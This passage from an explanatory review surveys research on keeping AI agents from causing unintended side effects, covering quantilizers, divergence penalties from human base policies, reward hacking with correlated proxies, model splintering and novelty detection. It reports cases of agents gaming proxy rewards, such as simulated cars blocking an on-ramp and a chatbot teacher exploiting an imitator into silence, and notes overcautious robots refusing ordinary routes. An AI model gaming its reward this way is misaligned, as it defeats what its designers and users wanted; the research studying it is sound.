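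The benchmark for these robots included 50,000 recorded steps of expert behaviour, and the method assumes a known reward. When Zhang and colleagues gave a simpler version the form of the constraint, it could locate a hidden boundary from a single demonstration. The true boundary was at −3 in two simulations. The estimate was −2.98 in one and −2.05 in the other, where the demonstration fitted the assumption of optimal behaviour less well. People at home seldom behave optimally, and someone who still walks around the spot where a table used to stand will seem to be following a rule.

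### Asking people about side effects

If a robot cannot tell whether people avoid an action out of habit or because it is prohibited, it can ask. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) study a robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as possible. The direct route crosses a rug, which the box would dirty. The designer did not think of this, so the robot does not know at first that rugs matter.

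The robot learns a penalty for side effects that is separate from the task reward. It puts the task first but accepts a limited loss in task performance, called the *slack*, to avoid side effects. An owner can choose this limit in seconds more easily than a weight for trading the penalty off against the reward. The robot finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by planning its route twice, the second time without any action known to do damage. If the fastest route takes 10 seconds and the fastest clean one takes 12, the slack is 2 seconds. If the clean route took ten times as long, the owner might prefer a faster route that leaves some dirt on the rug.

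Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways of learning the penalty, using the box task and a driving task in which a car can splash pedestrians. Pushing the box over one type of surface was a severe side effect with a penalty of 10, and pushing it over another was a mild one with a penalty of 5. The table gives the results for settings where the robot could avoid all side effects.

| Feedback | What the robot receives | Result |
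|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction after 500 queries |
| Strict approval | Whether an action has any side effect | Large reduction after 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | Whether an action has a severe side effect | Robot does not learn about mild side effects |
| Corrections | A better action whenever a person stops it | Few samples needed |
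| Demonstrations | Complete runs to compare with its own plan | Better than no feedback, but more runs did not always help |
| Exploration | Penalties for actions it tries in a simulator | Worked after a reasonable number of runs |

Random queries work well, but they require people to put an exact number on the harm done by an arbitrary action, which few could do. Corrections are more natural to give, though someone has to watch the robot the whole time. Strict approval did worse when every route caused some damage, because the robot could not distinguish mild side effects from severe ones.

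All the methods generalise from features of the situation. In the box task, these were whether the robot was pushing the box and what surface it was on. When the researchers removed the surface from the robot's description of the world, the robot learned less well because it could not detect why the same action was only sometimes harmful. The method also handles only immediate damage, so it would not help with a vase that falls several steps later.

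In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose what to ask a person and how. In their version of the vase example, breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. The robot groups similar situations and asks more questions about those where earlier answers differed from what it expected. It then chooses a form of feedback based on how informative that form has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond. In simulations, this made learning more efficient. The researchers assume that the person's answers are always correct.

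### Forbidden, impossible or never needed

A change may be missing from the examples because people aren't allowed to make it, can't make it, or never had a reason to. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count the first two as constraints. In their example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine, but an observer sees only that the car stays within both limits.

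| Method | Forbidden | Impossible for people | Never needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelisting | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised |
| Constraint inference | Forbidden if it would have paid | Forbidden if it would have paid and the model treats it as possible | Allowed |
| Approval | Allowed until a person disapproves | Allowed until a person disapproves | Allowed until a person disapproves |
| Corrections and demonstrations | Penalised where the person chose otherwise | Penalised where the person chose otherwise | Penalised where the person chose otherwise |

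Feedback can fail to resolve the ambiguity, as the last row shows. After a correction, the robot assumes that every other action in that situation is unacceptable. If its owner steers it to the left of the rug, it learns that going right is wrong too, even if the floor there is bare. When it learns from demonstrations, it penalises its own action wherever the person acted differently. Anand and Saisubramanian also let people pick the safer of two actions. If both are safe, the person picks one at random, and the robot labels the other as harmful.

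A robot can be too cautious or too permissive about changes that nobody needed. A whitelisting robot will not move the sofa to clean behind it, which is a nuisance. A robot that infers constraints may break a vase in a corner that no demonstrator had reason to enter. Inference from the state of a room fails there for much the same reason. Demonstrations of more tasks would help if one of them led people into that corner.

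Changes that people cannot make matter most when the robot is stronger than they are. For example, nobody walks through a thin partition wall to reach the kitchen, although it would be quicker. If the robot's model includes that route, the robot will infer that the route is forbidden. This is the right result, even though people were stopped by the wall and not by a rule. If the robot instead learned what is physically possible from human movements, its model will not include the route, and it will infer no constraint against taking it. It might later discover that it can push through the plasterboard, and it would have learned no reason not to.

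Turner proposes that a robot with a whitelist should ask about an unlisted change when that change alone prevents many otherwise rewarding plans. The robot could get permission to move a sofa this way, and its owner could refuse to let it go through a wall. But the robot should gain nothing from getting permission, or it will have a reason to influence the answer.

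## Keeping behaviour close to what people usually do

A robot can also use records of human behaviour to learn a *base policy*, a model of how trusted people usually act. The designer then limits how far the robot may depart from that policy to do its task better. The robot doesn't have to work out which actions people avoid, or why. The damage it can still do depends on how the designer measures the departure and how well the base policy describes people's behaviour.

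### Sampling from the best usual actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an agent called a *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer takes a distribution of actions, for example those a person might take, ranks them by expected task reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it copies people, and as *q* shrinks it behaves increasingly like an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

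Let p(a) be the probability of action *a* under the base policy and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the top fraction get a probability of zero. Those inside it keep their relative proportions, but their probabilities now have to add up to 1 instead of *q*, so each grows by a factor of 1/q. (An action on the border grows by less.) For every action, therefore,

P(a) ≤ p(a) / q

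Now let c(a) be the harm that action *a* does, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base policy. Suppose one person in 10,000 walks straight through the vase, and this route earns the highest task reward. An agent that maximises the reward breaks the vase every time. With *q* = 0.01, this route makes up one hundredth of the top 1% of actions, so the quantilizer breaks the vase once in 100 crossings, which is the maximum under the bound. With *q* = 0.1, it breaks the vase once in 1,000 crossings.

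The designer doesn't need to know c(a). Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected task reward. An agent that accepts any plan above some fixed reward has no such limit, because driving through the vase earns enough reward to be accepted.

A designer could approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 plans from the base policy, scoring them, and choosing one of the best ten at random. This takes a lot of computation when *q* is very small. GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

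### What the bound assumes

The guarantee is useful only if the base policy rarely causes harm. If people broke the vase on one crossing in 50, the bound for *q* = 0.01 would be twice the harm of breaking it every time, so it would rule nothing out. Ryan Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, gives a reason to expect the harms that matter here to be rare under the base policy. A teacher writing the reward may forget some possible failures, but will probably remember to include mistakes that the teacher often makes, such as knocking over vases.

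The bound also requires each action to be as harmless when the robot does it as when a person does. Walking across an ordinary floor does not meet this condition if the robot weighs half a tonne.

The bound also assumes that harm is never negative, so a benefit cannot cancel it. Surgeons cut people open, which is very harmful apart from what it achieves. A quantilizer that copies surgeons could do up to 1/q times as much cutting, and the bound doesn't ensure that patients benefit in proportion. MIRI notes the more general weakness that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

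Taylor showed that quantilizers also do badly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose a robot has to dry a wet table quickly. It can open the window, move the vase from the table to the windowsill, and switch on a fan. Each step helps, and people take each one time in ten, independently of the others. All three together blow the vase off the sill, which happens to people once in 1,000 times. If each step makes up the best tenth of the available choices, a robot that quantilizes each decision separately with *q* = 0.1 takes all three every time. The vase then falls 1,000 times as often as it does with people, although each action is only ten times as likely.

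If the robot quantilizes over whole plans instead, it breaks the vase at most 10 times in 1,000. But the base policy is more likely to break something during a longer plan. Someone who breaks a vase once in 10,000 crossings has almost a 10% chance of breaking one in 1,000 crossings. If a single plan covers all 1,000 crossings, the bound for *q* = 0.01 exceeds 100%.

### Penalising divergence

A designer can also let the robot choose freely and subtract a penalty for behaving differently from the base policy. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

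KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / β(a) )

Here π is the robot's policy and β is the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if the robot ever does something that has zero probability under the base policy. Chatbot developers use this penalty in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where a language model learns to earn a reward based on people's judgements while staying close to the model it started from.

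Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, compare a limit on KL divergence with a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability. Under a total variation limit, an agent could shift a little probability to an action that no person ever takes. They prove that only the actions that are best for the agent's reward would gain probability, which is what a designer with a faulty reward wants to avoid. A KL limit at least keeps the probability of an action at zero if people never take it.

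A quantilizer has a low KL divergence from its base policy. None of its actions is more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base policy, so the divergence is at most log(1/*q*), or 4.6 nats for *q* = 0.01. But a low divergence doesn't guarantee that every action stays within that limit. If an action has a probability of one in a trillion under the base policy, an agent can raise it to one in ten with a divergence of only about 2.4 nats. An agent limited to 4.6 nats could therefore make a very rare disaster 100 billion times as likely, whereas the quantilizer could make it at most 100 times as likely.

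### Ordinary actions, extraordinary states

A policy that looks normal at every step can still lead to outcomes that people almost never cause. Suppose a vase stands 80 cm from the left edge of a sideboard, and a person who dusts there each day moves it 1 cm to the left or right with equal probability. A robot does the same but moves it left 60% of the time, perhaps because that takes slightly less effort. The robot's policy diverges from the person's by only 0.02 nats a day. Yet within 400 days the robot has more than an even chance of pushing the vase off that edge, compared with about 1 in 16,000 for the person.

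The total divergence over the 400 days is about 8 nats, so a limit on the total would have caught some of this drift, while a limit on the daily average would not. Another option is to compare the *states* the two policies lead to. An *occupancy measure* is the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action, usually with less weight on later steps. The robot's occupancy measure includes many days with the vase near the edge, and the person's includes almost none.

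A state-based penalty is related to scoring outcomes by log Q, but it compares whole distributions, which removes the incentive to aim for the single most probable state. In the 100-house example, an agent that always mended every vase would incur a penalty of 10.5 nats, because it would make a very rare outcome certain. An agent that left the houses as they were would incur no penalty.

State-based limits may also suit a robot that is not built like a person. A robot on wheels cannot copy human footsteps, but it can keep to the places where people walk and avoid knocking over furniture.

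### When a high score stops meaning a good result

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why staying near a base policy should help. The paper studies *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward while doing badly at what its designer wanted. Designers usually choose a stand-in for the true reward, called a *proxy*, because it correlates with the true reward in familiar behaviour. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the aim is to shorten everybody's journey. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds mean shorter journeys when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramp, so traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

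Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The task reward for crossing a room fits this definition. In records of people crossing rooms, quick crossings are generally good ones, since hardly anybody gets across quickly by breaking things. The correlation fails on the route through the vase, which people in the records almost never take.

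Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and g the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · ( g − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The last quantity, χ² (chi-squared), measures how far the two occupancy measures diverge. It is the average ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, taken over the states and actions the new policy visits, minus one. With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.44, the true gain is at least 0.35. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the agent may have made things worse. The theorem holds only if the new policy visits no state-action pair that the base policy never visits.

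The χ² divergence penalizes making rare events more likely much more heavily than KL divergence does. Raising an action's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten gives a KL divergence of 2.4 nats but a χ² divergence of about ten billion.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five simulations: traffic, pandemic lockdown policy, insulin dosing for diabetics, a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, and a chatbot. The pandemic proxy leaves out political cost, and the insulin proxy puts the price of insulin before health. In the gridworld, the robot also earns reward for standing in a spot from which all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using χ² with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

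| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Not tested |

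Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. The action-based penalty prevented the worst results but did not improve on the base policy in the pandemic or insulin simulations. The insulin simulation resembles the sideboard example. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the usual doses, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual blood sugar levels applies directly to this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no action-based penalty can guarantee an improvement.

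State-based penalties were not always better. A penalty on states alone did best in the pandemic simulation but scored only −2.18 in traffic, hardly better than the base policy. In the chatbot simulation, each reply counts as a single action with no later state, so the two kinds of penalty are identical.

Choosing the penalty weight is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the method. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weight using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) did the same for the divergence penalties in its comparisons. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, state-based penalties worked over a wider range of weights than action-based ones, so a designer who has to guess the weight is more likely to succeed with them.

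### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with this method still sometimes went where the base policy never goes. The method can't calculate the divergence between occupancy measures exactly in a large simulation, so it trains a second neural network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. They attribute the failure to too little training of this network. More training considerably reduced these visits.

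They also changed the objective. Their agent considers every true reward that would have the assumed correlation with the proxy, and maximises its result under the worst of them. This leads to a slightly tighter bound:

G ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

In the example above, it guarantees a true gain of 0.40 instead of 0.35. In the paper's tests, the new agents had better worst-case results than the original method and similar true rewards. However, the worst-case scores exclude runs that visited states and actions the base policy never visits, and the paper reports how common those runs are separately. These are the runs where the theory sets no limit on the damage the agent could do.

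One variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did very well when this assumption was right, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features that were missing in training. The version without the assumption lost very little in that case. This favours the more general version for avoiding side effects, because the vase is a feature that the designer forgot to include.

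### Rare errors with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and examines how quickly large errors become rare under the base policy. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

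Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. An agent that raises this to one in 100 gains about 10 or more in average reward, for a penalty of 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000, the gain is at least as large and the penalty falls to 0.0003 nats. By targeting ever larger and rarer errors, the agent can get an arbitrarily high average reward for almost no penalty. The rest of the time it behaves like the base policy, so true utility hardly improves.

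The trick isn't worthwhile when the error is *light-tailed*. If the chance of an error larger than *t* is e⁻ᵗ, the first of these changes takes about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit if true utility has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

They then tested two reward models for chatbots, mainly by examining the rewards for tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, although one set of random texts was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. An agent that used the highest-reward text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light tails are not sufficient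 either, because real errors are probably not independent of true utility. Earlier work had found that chatbots get worse when training pushes a proxy reward too far.

The objection matters less for a robot that earns at most 1 for crossing a room, because errors in that reward can't be very large. Kwa and colleagues suggest bounding rewards, but note that this can introduce new mistakes. For example, a stock-trading agent with a cap on its reward would have no reason to avoid very large losses.

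They argue that a KL penalty on states has the same weakness as one on actions. A quantilizer avoids this weakness because it can make an error of any size at most 1/q times as likely. The χ² penalty also resists the trick in the example. It is about 100,000 for the first change and 100 million for the second, so it increases as the errors get rarer. It would fail for errors with still heavier tails, such as 1/t^1.5, which have no finite variance.

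### Imitators that cannot rule things out

Cohen and colleagues raise an objection that also applies to quantilizers and χ² penalties. Nobody has the exact distribution of human behaviour, so the base policy is a model that has learned to predict people. A good predictor is uncertain in new situations and gives some probability to things people would never do. An agent that seeks reward can exploit that uncertainty.

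Suppose no person would ever drive a robot through the vase, but the imitator assigns this a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it was trained on only a few hundred crossings. A robot that breaks the vase once in 1,000 crossings would have zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people. A quantilizer that samples from the imitator with *q* = 0.01 could break the vase on one crossing in ten.

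More data would reduce the error for ordinary crossings, but Cohen and colleagues show that it helps very little in unprecedented situations. Their proof concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of what people do and gives shorter ones more weight. For each explanation of how people behave, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave that way until some event happens for the first time, and then maximise a certain reward. Until the event happens, both explanations fit the data equally well.

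If the second explanation needs 20 more bits than the first, it keeps about a millionth of the first's weight. Once the event occurs, the agent can pursue its reward for the rest of its existence with a total penalty of 20 bits, or about 14 nats. This penalty doesn't depend on how long the agent runs or how much data the imitator had. More data only increases the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, and does so extremely slowly.

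To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, was both the base policy and the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. It used most of the budget early, after which silence was the predictable way to continue. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently.

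A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep answering with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the base model's teacher above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty messages, although the divergence per word was lower. Developers should therefore limit the total divergence rather than the average.

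The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can, with little penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, but not that the strategies with the highest rewards are generally simple. The agents were also not capable enough to do anything more harmful than be rude.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps every model of human behaviour that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. Suppose one model gives the detour 0.95 and the route through the vase 0.05, while another gives them 1 and 0. The policy then takes the detour with probability 0.95 and never takes the vase route. With the remaining probability of 0.05, it asks a person what to do.

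If the true description of the people is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. An agent within some KL limit of the imitator is then also within that limit of the people. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The drawback is that somebody has to be available to answer the agent's requests. The cubes of the probabilities of asking provably add up to a finite number, so requests become rarer, but they may never stop. An agent whose probability of asking falls as 1/√t would meet this condition and still ask about 2,000 times in its first million decisions. The method is also impossible to compute exactly, and nobody knows how to approximate it well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models side by side might be a start,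 but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### Doing better than people usually do

Any such limit also keeps the agent from improving much on the people it copies. Cohen and colleagues accept this and expect at best "decently-superhuman performance" from their own proposal. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to avoid the trade-off by not using a base policy. Their agent first learns what to value from experiences in which it cannot cheat. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the experience and one without, and scores both by its current values. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

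In one gridworld, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a tile at the bottom gives a false reward of 5. An ordinary agent moves the box down to keep collecting this reward. The new agent predicts that learning from the tile would make it stop moving the box up, so it does not learn from it. Across four gridworlds and three simulated-robot tasks, the new agent did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks, it clearly outperformed agents that had stopped learning after the initial training.

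The method works because cheating takes the agent away from something it already values, which side effects usually don't do. A robot that has learned to value only reaching the far wall quickly would probably score the route through the vase as an improvement, since Opryshko and colleagues intend their agent to accept shorter paths. That route would at least count as unusual under a limit based on human behaviour.

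## When features are new or usual correlations break

A model of normal conditions is most accurate about frequent events, but an agent needs it most when something happens for the first time, because the designer is least likely to have planned for that case. The model then has no data on the event, and rules that always gave the same result in familiar surroundings may start to give different ones.

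### A red, furred cube

Armstrong illustrates the problem with two kinds of object borrowed from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Rubes* are smooth red cubes, and *bleggs* are furred blue eggs that glow in the dark. Suppose a person trains an AI to count rubes and labels each object by its colour alone. The AI also detects shape, texture and glow. All four features coincide in training, so the AI could learn any of the rules below. Each gives a rube 1 point and a blegg 0. ("Dark" means that the object doesn't glow.)

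| Rule | Rube | Blegg | Red, furred, dark cube | Blue, smooth, dark cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The last rule is Armstrong's example of what an AI might learn. It has colour backwards, but ordinary rubes and bleggs would never expose the mistake. This does no harm even when the AI can see only an object's colour, because it can infer from past correlations that a red object is also a smooth, dark cube. The mistake matters once these features no longer occur together.

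Q gives a red, furred cube a probability near zero. From this, the AI can tell that the object is unusual, but not whether to count it as a rube. The same problem can arise in a restaurant. If a diner asks for a box to take the sushi home, the sushi is gone and the diner is unfed. The earlier table of sushi outcomes gave that combination a probability of 0.005, whether the diner or the agent took the dish.

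*Model splintering* is Armstrong's term for what happens when a concept's usual features come apart and the concept no longer clearly applies. He makes this more precise for rewards. Let *g* turn a detailed description of a situation into the older, coarser description. A new reward R* is consistent with the old reward R if

R*(e) = R(g(e))

for every situation *e* that the old model covered. The reward has splintered if several simple versions of R* pass this test but disagree about other situations. They have to be simple because a rule such as "count every red object except this one" would pass too. Armstrong doesn't settle how to measure simplicity or how much disagreement to tolerate. With no tolerance at all, one odd object among a billion rubes would be enough to splinter the reward.

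A better sensor can have the same effect as a new object. Suppose all the rubes in training contained palladium, and the AI later learns to detect metals. It may find that many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium, although they look the same as before.

In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. They argue that every concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features, so any of them could splinter if those correlations break.

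### Noticing the disagreement

An agent can look for splintering by keeping several simple rules that fit its training data and comparing their outputs. For the red, furred cube, the four rules give 1, 0, 1 and 0.5. Armstrong suggests asking a person when the rules disagree like this, which reserves slow and expensive human feedback for cases where the answer matters.

The agent could also use disagreement between rules to decide how cautious to be. Armstrong objects that a quantilizer's parameter *q* gives no guidance on when to be more conservative. An agent that compares rules can work normally among ordinary rubes and become more cautious only when the rules disagree.

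The agent should check the rules against its original training data rather than its latest model. Suppose an AI that represents only colour learns to count red objects, takes this rule into a wider environment, and later learns about shape. The rule still looks unambiguous because it refers only to colour, but the training data would show that counting cubes had fitted equally well.

This test cannot reveal a feature that the agent doesn't represent. An AI that represents only colour will count the furred cube without flagging it as unusual. Asking people also has limits, because their own concepts can splinter. Armstrong asks whether someone without a sense of identity or continuous experience could be happy, and thinks this question has no answer yet. More feedback would not help in such cases, because people have no preference for it to reveal.

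### Letting features vary

Armstrong suggests exempting features such as the date from the penalty, and also letting chosen features *decorrelate*, so that the agent may break the usual connection between them.

His example is a medical AI trained on healthy people, whose digestion and brain activity both work. A designer who cares more about the brain could let the two become uncorrelated. Suppose both work in 98% of a hospital's records, neither works in 1%, only digestion works in 0.5%, and only brain activity works in 0.5%. The table shows the penalty compared with a patient in whom both work.

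| Patient's condition | Joint model | Decorrelated | Digestion exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the brain works | 5.3α | 4.2α | 0 |
| Only digestion works | 5.3α | 4.2α | 4.2α |
| Neither works | 4.6α | 8.4α | 4.2α |

The joint model can reward further harm when a usual correlation breaks. If a patient's digestion has failed but their brain still works, the agent gains 0.7α by stopping the brain, because the two usually fail together. Decorrelation removes this incentive by multiplying the features' separate probabilities, but it still penalises a treatment that saves the brain at the expense of digestion. Exempting digestion from the penalty allows that treatment, but it also lets the agent ruin a healthy patient's digestion for a trivial gain elsewhere.

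For the sushi dish, decorrelation has the opposite effect, because the agent then gains by taking food from a hungry diner. The designer therefore has to know which correlations people care about.

If the designer exempts the hour as well as the date, Q no longer reflects that houses are usually quiet at night, so vacuuming at 3 a.m. carries no penalty. Exempting only the date would avoid this.

Armstrong also considers a self-driving taxi that learns from human trips to the airport. On those trips, the passengers always arrived alive and the car was always yellow, so the taxi can't learn from them that survival matters more than color. A designer who wants the taxi to outperform human drivers might let speed vary but require everything else to stay as usual. But the records include no trips at 200 km/h, so the taxi has to predict how fast it can go without killing its passengers.

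Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned that a system optimising some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Any feature exempted from the side-effect penalty could be pushed to extremes in this way, unless something else in the reward depends on it.

### Planning for the worst reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for unfamiliar environments that doesn't start from Q. The robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, taking into account the environment the designer expected the reward to be used in.

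In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so she doesn't think of lava. The robot considers many possible true rewards, each with a list of weights *w* for the features of a route. It assumes that Alice chose her written reward w̃ because it produced good routes on her test maps:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp( β · w · φ̃ )

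Here φ̃ is the average of the features along the routes that her reward produces in training, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each *w* given w̃. It learns something about grass this way but nothing about lava, because no training route could cross lava. A true reward with a weight of −10 on lava explains Alice's choice just as well as one with +10.

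Averaging these rewards would waste that information, because −10 and +10 cancel. The robot instead draws a sample of possible rewards and assumes the worst of them on each square:

best route = argmax Σₜ min_w w · φ(sₜ)

If the direct route crosses two lava squares and the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and +10, the robot counts the lava as −20, so it would accept a detour that lowers its reward by 1.

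The worst case also depends on which features count as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results when they used the average features of training routes as zero. The robot then tries by default to match the features it would have met in training, so this method also relies on a simple description of normal conditions.

"Inverse Reward Design" trained a robot on maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass and tested it on maps with 5% lava. In the easier tests, the robot could recognise lava, although Alice's reward didn't mention it. In the harder tests, it received 50 numbers for each square and had no lava detector. Robots using the paper's method entered lava less often than robots that took Alice's reward literally, and they avoided it reliably in the easier tests.

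Another test resembled the rubes. Two sensors always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one mistook for grass and the other for a target. The robot preferred a target that both sensors recognised.

All the robots did worse when Alice based her reward on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. The classifier was fairly likely to classify at least one lava square as a target. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features. If the features were only the red, green and blue values of each square, there might be no set of weights that describes what Alice wants.

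Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of "a giant pot of gold", which would be as unfamiliar as lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) reports a similar problem for a robot that subtracts the variance of the possible rewards from their average. While the robot was still unsure of the true reward, it took very safe routes that earned much less reward. A household robot of this kind might refuse to cross a new cork floor, even if that is the only way to the kitchen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be needed.

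### When the unfamiliar looks normal

Before an agent can ask or slow down, it has to notice that something is new. If programmers supply a few features, the agent can check how often a combination of them has occurred. A robot that works from camera images needs a learned *density model*, which estimates how probable images like the current one are.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the average number of bits the model needed for each colour value in an image, where fewer bits mean a higher probability. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.464 bits, while photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from the training data, needed 2.389.

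Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. An agent rewarded with α times the natural logarithm of this density would gain about 2,300α by replacing a typical view of a dog with a typical house number. Images of a single uniform colour scored even better, at 0.589 bits per colour value. A robot with this reward could earn a high reward by hanging a plain sheet in front of its camera.

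Two other types of density model made the same mistake, and averaging five Glow models didn't correct it. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher probability to animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues explained that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, because their colour values have a similar average but vary less. Making images greyer, which reduces their variation, also raised their probability.

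Later papers explain this failure in overlapping ways. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) links it to new data that are simpler than the training data. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews the typical-set explanation and the argument that fine detail shared by many kinds of image dominates the score.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, build on an equation that shows how simplicity can outweigh unfamiliarity. If P is the distribution of normal data, N is the distribution of new data, and the density model is perfect, then

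average log P (normal data) − average log P (new data) = KL(N ‖ P) + H(N) − H(P)

The entropy, H, measures how varied the data are. In the 100-house example, the divergence is 10.5, H(N) is zero and H(P) is 32.5. The result is −22, which matches the agent's gain from mending every vase. With 1,000 houses, the gain would be 220.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that the density of normal data doesn't show whether an image is more likely to have come from somewhere else. Judging that would also require an estimate of how probable the image is among unfamiliar things. In one of their tests, detection steadily improved as they made a density model fit the normal data worse. A designer therefore can't assume that a more accurate Q will give a better alarm.

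### How well detection works now

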